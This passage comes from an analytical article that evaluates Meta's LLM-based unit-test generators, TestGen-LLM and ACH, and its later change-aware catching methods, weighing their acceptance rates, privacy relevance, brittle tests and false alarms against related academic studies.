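Measured against the 32,531 attempts that TestGen-LLM made in those two months, the 196 accepted tests amount to one for every 166 attempts.

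### Acceptance fell as preparation decreased

Engineers accepted 94% of the diffs they reviewed at the first Instagram test-a-thon, 90% at the second and 69% at the Facebook one. Over the same period, the TestGen-LLM team did less and less to prepare the diffs and the reviewers.

In November, the engineer leading the test-a-thon first tried three diffs on a component her team maintained, and found all three acceptable. The TestGen-LLM team then wrote the diff summaries by hand, using the tool's measurements. Many of the likely reviewers had just worked on tests in the same directories. In December, TestGen-LLM produced the Instagram diffs automatically, but two of the paper's authors looked at them before engineers did, and the engineers knew generated tests were coming. On Facebook, the tool submitted its diffs directly to engineers who had received no training or explanation.

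Careful preparation probably raised acceptance, but the Facebook test-a-thon also involved a different app, different engineers and nearly seven times as many diffs as the Instagram one that month. To isolate the effect of preparation, the team would have had to give similar tests to prepared and unprepared reviewers.

The Facebook trial is the best guide to ordinary use, and Alshahwan and colleagues call it "a realistic assessment" of how engineers respond to the tool. It supplied 208 of the 265 reviewed diffs, so it largely determines the overall figure. More than a fifth of its diffs received no review, which did not happen at either Instagram event. A company that generates many tests may therefore not have enough reviewers for them.

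### ACH: two teams with different standards

ACH began with a small trial of 30 diffs across several of Meta's apps and devices. Engineers accepted 23 as they were and 4 after simple changes, rejected 2, and left 1 unreviewed. The 27 accepted diffs were 90% of those submitted and 93% of those reviewed.

The 73% acceptance rate comes from two test-a-thons in the week of 9 December 2024. At Messenger, the same six engineers reviewed two batches of tests. Another six engineers took part at WhatsApp.

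| | Reviewed | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger, first batch | 50 | 47 | 94% |
| Messenger, second batch | 50 | 43 | 86% |
| WhatsApp | 91 | 50 | 55% |
| Total | 191 | 140 | 73% |

Messenger's engineers accepted 90% of their tests and WhatsApp's accepted 55%. The two teams reviewed similar numbers of tests, so the combined figure falls roughly midway between these rates and isn't representative of either team. Foster and colleagues note that the combined figure is very similar to TestGen-LLM's, but the match is probably a coincidence and is weak evidence that engineers value the two kinds of test equally.

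Foster and colleagues suggest that WhatsApp's engineers rejected more tests than Messenger's because the two teams had different cultures. Their other results support this, because WhatsApp's tests look slightly better on two measures. WhatsApp's engineers judged 39% of their tests relevant to privacy, compared with 33% at Messenger. Of all the tests ACH generated for each app, 64% added coverage for WhatsApp and 57% for Messenger.

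Expertise may also have contributed. All six WhatsApp reviewers had a background in both privacy engineering and testing, while some at Messenger may have had only basic experience of privacy work. In such small teams, one or two strict reviewers can also change the result. Each WhatsApp engineer reviewed about 15 tests, so two who rejected everything would account for about 30 of the team's 41 rejections. Foster and colleagues do not give results for individual reviewers.

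In its September 2025 post, Meta wrote that privacy engineers had accepted 73% "of the generated tests". ACH generated 571 tests in the deployment, but engineers at the test-a-thons reviewed only 191. Neither event included tests for Instagram or for Meta's headsets and glasses, so it is largely unknown how engineers on those products would have judged those tests.

### Screening out null-pointer tests

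Foster and colleagues at first expected engineers to reject tests unrelated to privacy. Before the first Messenger batch, they drew 60 tests at random and removed 10 that concerned only null pointer exceptions. Two of those 10 added coverage.

The engineers then accepted many tests they considered irrelevant to privacy, because they saw other benefits in them. Foster and colleagues concluded that their expectation had been wrong and chose the second batch at random, without screening it.

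Foster and colleagues do not report how many null-pointer tests the second batch contained or how many of these the engineers accepted, so the results do not show directly how engineers judged such tests. At the rate found in the first sample, the second batch would have contained about eight. Acceptance fell from 94% to 86% between the batches, but this is a difference of only four tests and could easily be chance.

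The screening also did not visibly make the tests more relevant. Engineers judged 30% of the scored tests in the screened batch to be possibly or definitely related to privacy, compared with 37% in the unscreened batch.

### How relevant the tests were to privacy

Foster and colleagues asked reviewers to score each test's relevance to privacy from 5 (definitely related) to 1 (definitely unrelated). Reviewers scored 175 of the 191 tests.

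| | 5: definitely related | 4: possibly related | 3: don't know | 2: possibly unrelated | 1: definitely unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger, first batch | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| Messenger, second batch | 4 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 19 |
| WhatsApp | 6 | 29 | 8 | 24 | 23 |
| Total | 15 | 48 | 13 | 35 | 64 |

The published figure of 36% (63 of 175 tests) combines the first two columns. Reviewers were sure that 15 of the 175 tests (9%) were related to privacy and that 64 (37%) were not.

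The scores in between are hard to interpret. Foster and colleagues noticed that reviewers often wrote similar comments about tests they scored 4 and tests they scored 2, because they were uncertain about both. The researchers therefore estimate that up to about two thirds of the tests might be relevant. The share could also be much lower, since only 9% were definitely relevant.

Foster and colleagues conclude that ACH improves privacy protection in about one third of cases. They do not report how many tests were both relevant and accepted, though, and a relevant test protects nothing if engineers reject it. Their totals put the number between 18 and 63. Messenger's engineers rejected only 10 tests, so they must have accepted at least 18 of the 28 they considered relevant. WhatsApp's engineers rejected 41, so they could have rejected all 35 of the tests they considered relevant, although that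 is unlikely. One third is therefore an upper limit, unless some of the tests with lower scores were also relevant.

### Why engineers rejected tests

Alshahwan and colleagues give a reason for each of the five tests rejected at the two Instagram events. Foster and colleagues describe the common reasons for rejection at the ACH test-a-thons without counting them.

| Reason for rejection | TestGen-LLM on Instagram | ACH at Messenger and WhatsApp |
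|---|---|---|
| No assertion | 2 | Not mentioned |
| More than one responsibility in a test | 2 | Not mentioned |
| Trivial code | 1 (a getter) | Common (for example, one-line functions) |
| No new coverage | Ruled out by the filter | Common |
| Unsuitable or outdated style | None | Some |

Engineers rejected or abandoned 69 TestGen-LLM diffs and 53 ACH tests, including the two in ACH's first trial. Exact reasons are available for only 5 of these 122. No reasons were published for the 64 Facebook diffs, whose reviewers had the least preparation.

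The two tests without assertions had passed TestGen-LLM's coverage filter because they ran new lines. The "single responsibility" rule makes test failures easier to diagnose. Suppose one test checks both that Ben cannot see a post and that the app formats the post's date correctly. If it fails, an engineer has to find out which feature is broken. The coverage filter does not discourage such tests and may favour them, because a test that does two things has two chances to reach a new line.

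Engineers praised the generated tests for imitating existing ones, but this imitation also led to the complaints about style. According to Alshahwan and colleagues, the tests copied the naming, comments and structure of the tests around them, and used helper functions that engineers had written for a particular component. A model also copies practices that the company is trying to abandon, and retraining it whenever a convention changes would be impractical. The team planned to address this with better prompts and with linters, which check code against style rules. A year later, reviewers were still rejecting some of ACH's tests for using deprecated interfaces, which engineers should no longer use.

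Harman and colleagues rely on reviewers to catch tests that record the wrong behaviour, but none of the published reasons for rejecting a test mentions this problem. With TestGen-LLM, reviewers must also judge whether a test is likely to catch a future fault, while ACH gives them an example of such a fault.

Harman and colleagues classify every ACH test that an engineer accepts as a strong hardening test, meaning one that passes today and should pass. This follows only if the engineer checked the expected result and judged it correctly. Foster and colleagues asked reviewers to assess the tests' usefulness as they would for any other diff, and an engineer could find a test useful without working out whether `canView` should return true or false in that case.

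The papers may report no rejections of tests for recording a fault because the code was correct, because reviewers missed the mistakes, or because nobody published the reasons. Meta could have distinguished these explanations by including some tests known to record a fault and counting how many the reviewers caught. Neither paper reports such an experiment.

### Why engineers accepted tests

Foster and colleagues used the comments on the 191 tests to identify two main reasons that engineers accepted a test. Some tests added line or branch coverage of non-trivial code. Others exercised a tricky corner case, such as a special value, even if they added no coverage. The researchers describe this as an anecdotal reading of the comments and give no counts.

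Coverage influenced reviewers even though ACH does not require tests to add any. In the first trial, engineers worked out the added coverage by hand and asked for ACH to report it automatically. Reviewers of TestGen-LLM's first eight diffs had also asked for coverage details for each file. By the time of the test-a-thons, an ACH diff listed any coverage the test added and the fault it caught. Harman and colleagues report that engineers were more likely to accept an irrelevant test if it improved coverage.

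Reviewers were thus partly judging ACH's tests by TestGen-LLM's standard. A simple explanation is that every ACH test kills a mutant, so reviewers need something else to choose between two tests, and coverage gives them a number to compare.

Reviewers may reject the tests that only ACH's filter can find. For example, a busy reviewer might mistake Ben's test for a near copy of Ana's. The mutant in the diff summary reduces this risk by showing what could go wrong without the test. Engineers in the first trial said such examples were very helpful for understanding the tests.

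### Useful tests or harmless additions

Foster and colleagues conclude that engineers found irrelevant tests useful for other reasons. Another possibility is that reviewers readily accept any test that looks harmless. Their published totals show how many tests scored 1 or 2 for relevance the engineers must have accepted:

| | Messenger | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Tests scored possibly or definitely unrelated | 52 | 47 |
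| Tests rejected, whatever their score | 10 | 41 |
| Unrelated tests accepted, at minimum | 42 | 6 |

At Messenger, engineers accepted at least 42 of the 52 tests they considered unrelated to privacy. At WhatsApp, they accepted at least 6 of 47, though the real number may be much higher. The claim that engineers were very willing to accept irrelevant tests is therefore well supported for the six-person Messenger team but uncertain for the WhatsApp team.

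Engineers can be expected to accept tests readily, because approving one takes very little effort and someone else often has to maintain it later. At a test-a-thon, engineers have also set aside time to improve the tests.

Engineers seem to be more selective about changes other than tests. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an AI agent at Meta that proposes fixes when tests fail. Engineers accepted and merged 25.5% of its nearly 1,600 diffs over three months, compared with 58% of TestGen-LLM's. Some of this gap must exist because repairing a fault is harder than adding a test, so the gap doesn't show how much more lenient reviewers are with tests.

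Other evidence favours Foster and colleagues' interpretation. WhatsApp's engineers rejected nearly half the tests they were given. They had originally asked for 12 tests each, and several then asked for more because they found the work rewarding. Reviewers also gave specific reasons for accepting tests, such as covering an awkward special case, and rejected tests that offered no such benefit. Meta's post adds that engineers valued evaluating tests instead of having to write them.

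Both explanations are probably partly right. Reviewers wanted some benefit, but some teams required much more than others. Meta could measure how much the filters contribute to acceptance by mixing in tests that build and pass but add no coverage and kill no mutant, without telling reviewers which were which. If engineers accepted these almost as often as the filtered tests, a 73% acceptance rate would be weak evidence that the filtered tests are valuable.

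Generated tests have also had a high acceptance rate outside Meta's test-a-thons. *PALM* (2025) describes a tool that generates tests for Rust programs. Its developers submitted 91 tests to eight open-source projects, where no such event encouraged the maintainers to accept them. The maintainers merged 80, or 88% of those submitted and 94% of those reviewed. They rejected five because the tests seemed redundant or added nothing beyond coverage, reasons similar to the complaints about ACH's tests.

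### Acceptance without close review

Accepted changes are not always reviewed carefully. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 changes proposed by coding agents to popular open-source projects. They found no recorded review for 61% of the changes. Only 16% had a review involving a person, and the researchers counted brief approvals such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review comments.

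*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) used the same collection to study changes that included tests. Projects merged 85% of the completed ones from OpenAI's Codex, about the same share as for Codex changes without tests. Half of the Codex changes with tests were merged or closed within roughly 36 seconds of submission. Developers may have read the code before submitting it, but a merge isn't evidence that they did.

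Meta's process is stricter, since an engineer reviewed each test counted in the 73%. But the open-source figures are a reason not to assume, when comparing acceptance rates, that every organisation reviews the tests it accepts equally carefully.

### Adoption in a later industrial deployment

A more recent deployment had a higher acceptance rate, but under quite different conditions. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes NL2Test, a system at a large internet company. An engineer describes a scenario in words and records the app's network traffic while carrying it out. NL2Test picks out the relevant requests, a step called carving, and turns them into a test with assertions.

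Between March and December 2025, NL2Test generated 3,196 tests, and engineers adopted 2,730 (85.4%). Because this is a share of all generated tests, the closest TestGen-LLM figure is 58%, not 73%. But people are more likely to use a test they asked for, and NL2Test's users had supplied a description and a recording for each test, whereas TestGen-LLM's diffs arrived unrequested. NL2Test also checks a sequence of requests between services, while TestGen-LLM tests a single class.

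Adoption varied even more between parts of the company than between Messenger and WhatsApp, for technical reasons. It was 50% and 56% in two business lines where content changed constantly and engineers often had to rewrite the assertions. In two others, which relied on unusual ways of exchanging data, adoption was 31% and 0% because NL2Test could not isolate the right requests. A low adoption rate can therefore result from a weakness in the tool as well as from a team's strictness.

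You et al. call engineers' willingness to merge generated code "the most rigorous measure" of its quality, but their own laboratory evaluation gives a reason to doubt this. They compared NL2Test's output for 51 scenarios with tests written by senior engineers. The generated test matched the engineers' test in every important respect in 42 scenarios, was partly correct in 8, and was wrong in 1. Of the 8 partly correct tests, 6 had missing or incorrect assertions.

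One of those six searched for the game Dota 2. The generated test checked only that the search returned some results, so it would still pass if they were the wrong games. The engineer's version also checked that the game's name appeared in the title. Comparing the two tests exposed the weakness, but an adoption rate would not, because a reviewer could reasonably accept a test that runs correctly and looks sensible.

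The paper by You et al. does not report how many tests engineers rejected for each reason, so its results cannot show whether those engineers applied the same standards as Meta's. Several teams told the researchers that adopted tests had exposed real faults, including logic errors and missing data, but the paper gives no count.

The Meta papers do not report what happened to tests after they were accepted either. Foster and colleagues point out that code review records each decision to accept machine-generated code. Meta could use those records to follow the 336 tests accepted at the five test-a-thons and count how many later caught a fault, raised a false alarm or were deleted. This would take a long time, since Becker and colleagues estimate that tests of these kinds fail on only about 1% of the diffs they run on.

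## How the surviving tests fare against real code changes

TestGen-LLM and ACH evaluate a test on the current code, but a hardening test is useful only if it fails when a later change introduces a fault. In November 2025, Becker and colleagues had both systems write tests for code from just before real, high-risk diffs, then ran those tests on the code after each diff. Of the tests that had passed the filters, about 1% failed.

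### Weak and strong catches

Harman and colleagues state the difference between hardening and catching tests formally. Let P be the code before a diff and R the code after it. A test t is a hardening test for P if it meets this condition, where Oracle is the result that the test ought to have:

Passes(P, t) and, for some R′, Fails(R′, t) and Oracle(R′, t) = fail

R′ is a possible next version, which nobody ever has to write. ACH's mutant serves as an example of one. A catching test has to fail on R itself. Harman and colleagues call any test that fails on R a weak catch, while Becker and colleagues also require it to pass on the parent version P, so that the failure points to the diff:

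- Weak catch: Passes(P, t) and Fails(R, t)
- Strong catch: a weak catch for which Oracle(R, t) = fail

A hardening test written for P becomes a weak catch if the diff makes it fail. Whether the catch is strong can depend on what the engineer intended. Suppose a diff makes `canView` return true for logged-out visitors when a post is public, and this test fails as a result:

```kotlin
assertFalse(canView(null, publicPost))
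```

The same failure, from the same code and test, is a false alarm if the engineer meant to open public posts to everyone and a strong catch if the engineer meant only to tidy the function.

### Ten days of high-risk diffs

The trial ran from 14 to 24 November 2025 on Meta's backend systems, which contain hundreds of millions of lines of code. A program trained on earlier changes picked the riskiest diffs. TestGen-LLM and ACH received only the code from before each diff, because they normally write tests for future changes. Becker and colleagues also ran TestGen-LLM without its coverage requirement, so that a test only had to build and pass. They compared the results with those of Meta's two newer methods, which do see the diff, on the same diffs.

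| Method | Tests | Weak catches | Share of tests | Diffs with tests | Diffs with a weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TestGen-LLM, no coverage requirement | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 1,185 | 43 (3.6%) |
| TestGen-LLM, must add coverage | 1,440 | 14 | 1.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| ACH | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 322 | 5 (1.6%) |
| "Dodgy diff" (sees the change) | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 654 | 26 (4.0%) |
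| Intent-aware (sees the change) | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 617 | 49 (7.9%) |

Tests that had to add coverage failed half as often as tests that only had to build and pass (1.0% compared with 2.0%), and ACH's tests failed about as rarely as those that had to add coverage. The counts are too small to rank ACH against TestGen-LLM with its coverage filter, because at TestGen-LLM's rate ACH would have had seven weak catches instead of six. The difference between 1.0% and 2.0% is based on more tests, but the 89 weak catches came from only 43 diffs, so they are not all independent evidence.

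Tests can also fail more often without giving better protection. Without the coverage filter, TestGen-LLM can produce a near copy of an existing test. If a diff breaks both, the copy counts as a weak catch even though the existing test was enough to flag the diff. Becker and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

The trial also tried each hardening test against only one diff, but an accepted test may stay in the code base for years. If each relevant diff had an independent 1% chance of making a test fail, the test would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 diffs. The true rate may well be lower for ordinary changes, since the trial's diffs were chosen for their risk.

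Meta argued in February 2026 that tests written for unknown future changes either catch nothing or raise false alarms. The trial supports the idea that such tests seldom fail on any one diff. It does not show that their failures are always false alarms, because Becker and colleagues do not report how many of the 109 weak catches from TestGen-LLM and ACH revealed real faults.

### Failing tests that ACH had thrown away

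Becker and colleagues also took 13,001 tests that ACH had discarded during its ordinary work because they failed on newly submitted diffs, and ran them on the parent versions. Only 29 (0.2%) passed there.

This lends some support to Meta's original decision to discard failing tests. The other 12,972 tests did not pass on the parent either, so most were probably incorrect. A few could have been correct tests of new features the parent lacked, or of faults it already had. Meta stopped looking for catches among these tests on 11 November 2025.

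### What seeing the change adds

The two change-aware methods adapt ACH's approach to new diffs. The "dodgy diff" method treats the diff itself as the planted fault, while the intent-aware method plants mistakes that the engineer could have made. The dodgy diff method is designed to produce many candidates, and later checks remove the false alarms. The intent-aware method generated about 1.3 tests for each diff it could test, compared with 2.5 for the dodgy diff method, but it produced a failing test for nearly twice as large a share of those diffs.

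Knowing what changed helps, but it is still hard to write a test that passes on one version of a program and fails on the other. Haratian and Akar's *PR-Aware Automated Unit Test Generation* (2026) used GPT-4o and EvoSuite, an older tool that does not use a language model, to generate tests meant to fail before a change and pass after it. For 64% of the changes, neither tool produced a meaningful test of this kind. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and 63% of its tests did not compile, so newer models would probably do better.

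The definition that both of Meta's methods use requires a test to pass on the parent version, so the test can catch damage to existing behaviour but not a mistake in something entirely new. For example, if a diff adds a function called `canComment`, no test that calls it will build on the parent.

### What the fourfold gain measures

Becker and colleagues report that the change-aware methods generated about four times as many weak catches as the hardening methods. The ratio fits the table if the two filtered hardening methods are the baseline:

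- Change-aware methods: 93 weak catches from 2,432 tests, or 3.8%
- TestGen-LLM with coverage and ACH: 20 from 2,194 tests, or 0.9%

The gain is much smaller, slightly less than double, against TestGen-LLM without the coverage requirement. That version produced weak catches on 43 diffs, compared with 49 for the intent-aware method, but it needed more than five times as many tests.

None of these ratios is based on confirmed bugs, but InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) presents the fourfold figure as an increase in bug detection. That would be right only if the same share of weak catches were strong for every method, which Becker and colleagues did not measure. A method that sees the diff could produce more failures by detecting changes the engineer intended.

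In Becker and colleagues' data, weak catches across both change-aware methods made up 13.4% of cases on diffs that engineers had accepted or landed, and 11.4% on diffs that they had abandoned, reverted or marked for further work. The difference may be chance, but it is a reason for caution, because if most weak catches revealed faults, we would expect them to be more common on the diffs that engineers did not accept. The researchers suggest that some abandoned diffs were unfinished and so gave the tests less to detect.

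*Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (Haroon, Khan and Gulzar, 2026) shows the same problem in smaller programs. The researchers made small edits that changed the behaviour of Java and Python programs, then had eight models write tests for the edited code. Of the 23,977 tests that failed, more than 99% passed on the original program, which the models had not been shown. The researchers think the models were recalling versions of these public programs from their training data.

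All of those tests have the pattern of a weak catch. Haroon and colleagues treated the edits as intended changes, so the failures are false alarms, but the tests would have been strong catches if the edits had been accidents. The contrast with Meta's 0.2% may arise because a model can memorise the earlier behaviour of a widely copied exercise but can hardly have done so for a private program.

### Forty-one engineers and eight confirmed faults

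To find out which weak catches were strong, Meta asked the engineers who had written the code. Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, it contacted 41 of them about failures that looked promising. It sent each engineer a short message rather than a test to debug. The message described how the behaviour had changed, for example that an expression that used to be true was now false, and asked whether the engineer expected this.

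Eight of the 41 cases (19.5%) were real faults. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 34%. After a detailed analysis, the team judged that four of the eight would have caused serious failures in production. Engineers added protective code in response to two of the others and abandoned the diff in the remaining two cases.

Becker and colleagues find the share of serious faults encouraging, because they would expect only 5% to 20% of ordinary bugs to be serious, but they say they have too few data points for strong claims. The paper is also slightly inconsistent. One passage gives seven confirmed faults, and another puts the serious share at 43%, which fits three out of seven but not four out of eight.

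The 19.5% comes from candidates that people had already chosen as the most promising, so it is not the share of all weak catches that were strong. Becker and colleagues write that almost all the weak catches they examined were false alarms. InfoQ reported that Meta had identified "41 issues", but the paper reports no confirmed fault for 33 of them.

The follow-up also does not cover the hardening tests in the November trial, because that trial had not yet taken place. It remains unknown whether any of the 20 weak catches from the filtered versions of TestGen-LLM and ACH was a real fault.

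Four false alarms for every fault is far worse than the standard Harman and colleagues had proposed a year earlier, that at least 80% of the failures shown to engineers should be real, or one false alarm for every four faults. Becker and colleagues defend the lower share of real failures by arguing that an engineer could dismiss a false alarm within a few minutes, while the change was still fresh in mind. Engineers take much longer to answer a question about the order of items in a large data structure than one about a single true-or-false value, so the system favours failures that are easy to explain.

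This defence does not apply to hardening tests, because one may fail years after anyone last thought about it, and the engineer who sees the failure may not have written the code.

### Brittle tests

In October and November 2025, Meta's engineers examined 600 weak catches by hand to learn what false alarms look like. Some had nothing to do with the test, such as a web server that was down. Many others came from tests that depended on how the code did its work instead of what it achieved. Becker and colleagues list the patterns without counting them. The examples in this table are illustrations:

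| Pattern | Why the test passes today | A harmless change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken mock | The stand-in supplies just what today's code asks for | The code asks the stand-in for something else |
| Reflection (inspecting code by its internal names) | The private field has the expected name | An engineer renames the field |
| Expected call counts | The code calls a helper function once | The code saves the answer and skips the call |
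| Fixed key order | The code lists "id" before "name" | The code lists "name" before "id" |

Such tests can pass all of TestGen-LLM's and ACH's filters. They compile, and they pass five times because the internal details do not change between runs. They may also reach a new line or kill a mutant. Suppose a new version of `canView` looks up the audience in a separate store, and a test replaces that store with a mock:

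```kotlin
canView(ben, post, store)               // ignores the answer
verify(store, times(1)).load(post)      // requires exactly one lookup
```

This test checks only that the code looks up the post's audience, not whether Ben can see the post. If ACH planted a fault that let in every logged-in viewer without that lookup, the test would fail and ACH would count a kill. But the test would miss a leak in which the code looked up the audience and ignored it, and it would raise a false alarm if an engineer sped up the app by using a saved copy of the audience.

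Neither running a test five times nor planting a fault can expose this weakness, because both filters run the test only on unchanged code or on code that has been made worse. A brittle test fails on code that has changed but is still correct. One remedy would be to rewrite the class without changing its results and require each test to pass on the rewritten version too. A language model could write such versions, but someone would have to check that they behaved the same as the original.

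Meta instead turned the patterns into rules that screen failures after they occur. The rules also look for signs that a failure may reveal a real bug, such as a change in behaviour when the engineer meant only to restructure the code. Several language models also judge whether each failure looks unexpected, given the diff and its apparent purpose.

Discarding the failures to which these models gave the lowest scores cut human reviewers' work by about 70%. The models were more than 98% precise in recognising false alarms, but Becker and colleagues point out that calling every failure a false alarm would also have scored highly. They believe they discarded no real faults, but they do not report measuring this.

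Similar rules could help screen hardening tests before they enter the code base, because a program can recognise reflection and expected call counts in the text of a test without waiting for a failure. This would be useful if Meta follows another of the paper's suggestions and keeps hardening tests as a by-product of the search for catches. In the month from 11 November 2025, about 8,000 of the 8,800 tests that the change-aware methods generated passed on the new code.

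### Tests that keep a fault in place

Other hardening tests raise false alarms because they recorded a fault as correct behaviour from the start. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) followed such tests through the history of the open-source Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas.

Researchers planted faults in 145 past code changes and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but a model-written test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Between 8% and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code.

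A filter like Meta's would keep only the tests that passed on the faulty code. Of those tests, 11% for Qiskit, 21% for SciPy and 29% for pandas asserted that the faulty behavior was correct. These shares would be much lower in ordinary code, because every change in the experiment contained a fault. The experiment also had no human reviewers, who might have rejected some of the tests.

Between 37% and 57% of the tests that treated a fault as correct behavior required an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of the tests that revealed a fault. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an exception, and the generated test required that exception. A reviewer could therefore look more carefully at any test that requires normal use to fail.

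Charoosaei and colleagues then carried each fault and its test forward through up to 49 later changes. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed only with the fault present. Nearly all the rest dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The survival rate is high partly because the researchers put the same fault back into each later version, and a test that passes only with a fault is unlikely to stop doing so while that fault is there.

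A test written by the project's developers would later have exposed the fault in 36% of cases for SciPy, but in only 6% for Qiskit and 8% for pandas. Developers of Qiskit and pandas would therefore seldom learn from other tests that the generated test was wrong, and might first find out when a correct fix made it fail.

### Model-written and human tests on 29 Python bugs

The trials at Meta did not compare generated tests with human-written ones. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison on 29 historical bugs in open-source Python projects. It counts a bug as detected if a test fails on the faulty version and passes on the repaired one. Tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 20 of the 29 bugs (69%), and the projects' existing human-written tests detected 5 (17%).

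The model could use the fix and a description of the bug, whereas people had written the existing tests before the bug was known or without reference to it. Collections of historical bugs also put existing tests at a disadvantage, because a bug that those tests catch is less likely to survive long enough to be recorded. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can write a test for a known bug, but not that models write better tests than people.

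Vathana and colleagues also found that model-written and human-written tests had similar line coverage, at 88.5% and 84.8%. They conclude that coverage is a poor guide to fault detection. However, the coverage figures are averages over 52 tasks, 23 of which were not among the historical bugs, so the comparison between coverage and fault detection is inexact.

The model's tests also averaged 31 lines, against fewer than 10 for the human tests, so engineers would have more to read and maintain. But they contained more assertions and used more unusual inputs. For a function that reads subtitle times, the model's test used values such as ".5s", with no digit before the decimal point, while the human test used mostly common formats.

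ACH comes closer to these conditions than Meta's other hardening system, TestGen-LLM, because its model is also given the fault that the test has to catch. But ACH plants that fault itself, while the model in this experiment was given information about a real one. Vathana and colleagues recommend generating tests when an engineer fixes a bug, since the bug's description and the fix are then both available. They also propose giving human developers the same information to compare their skill with that of models.
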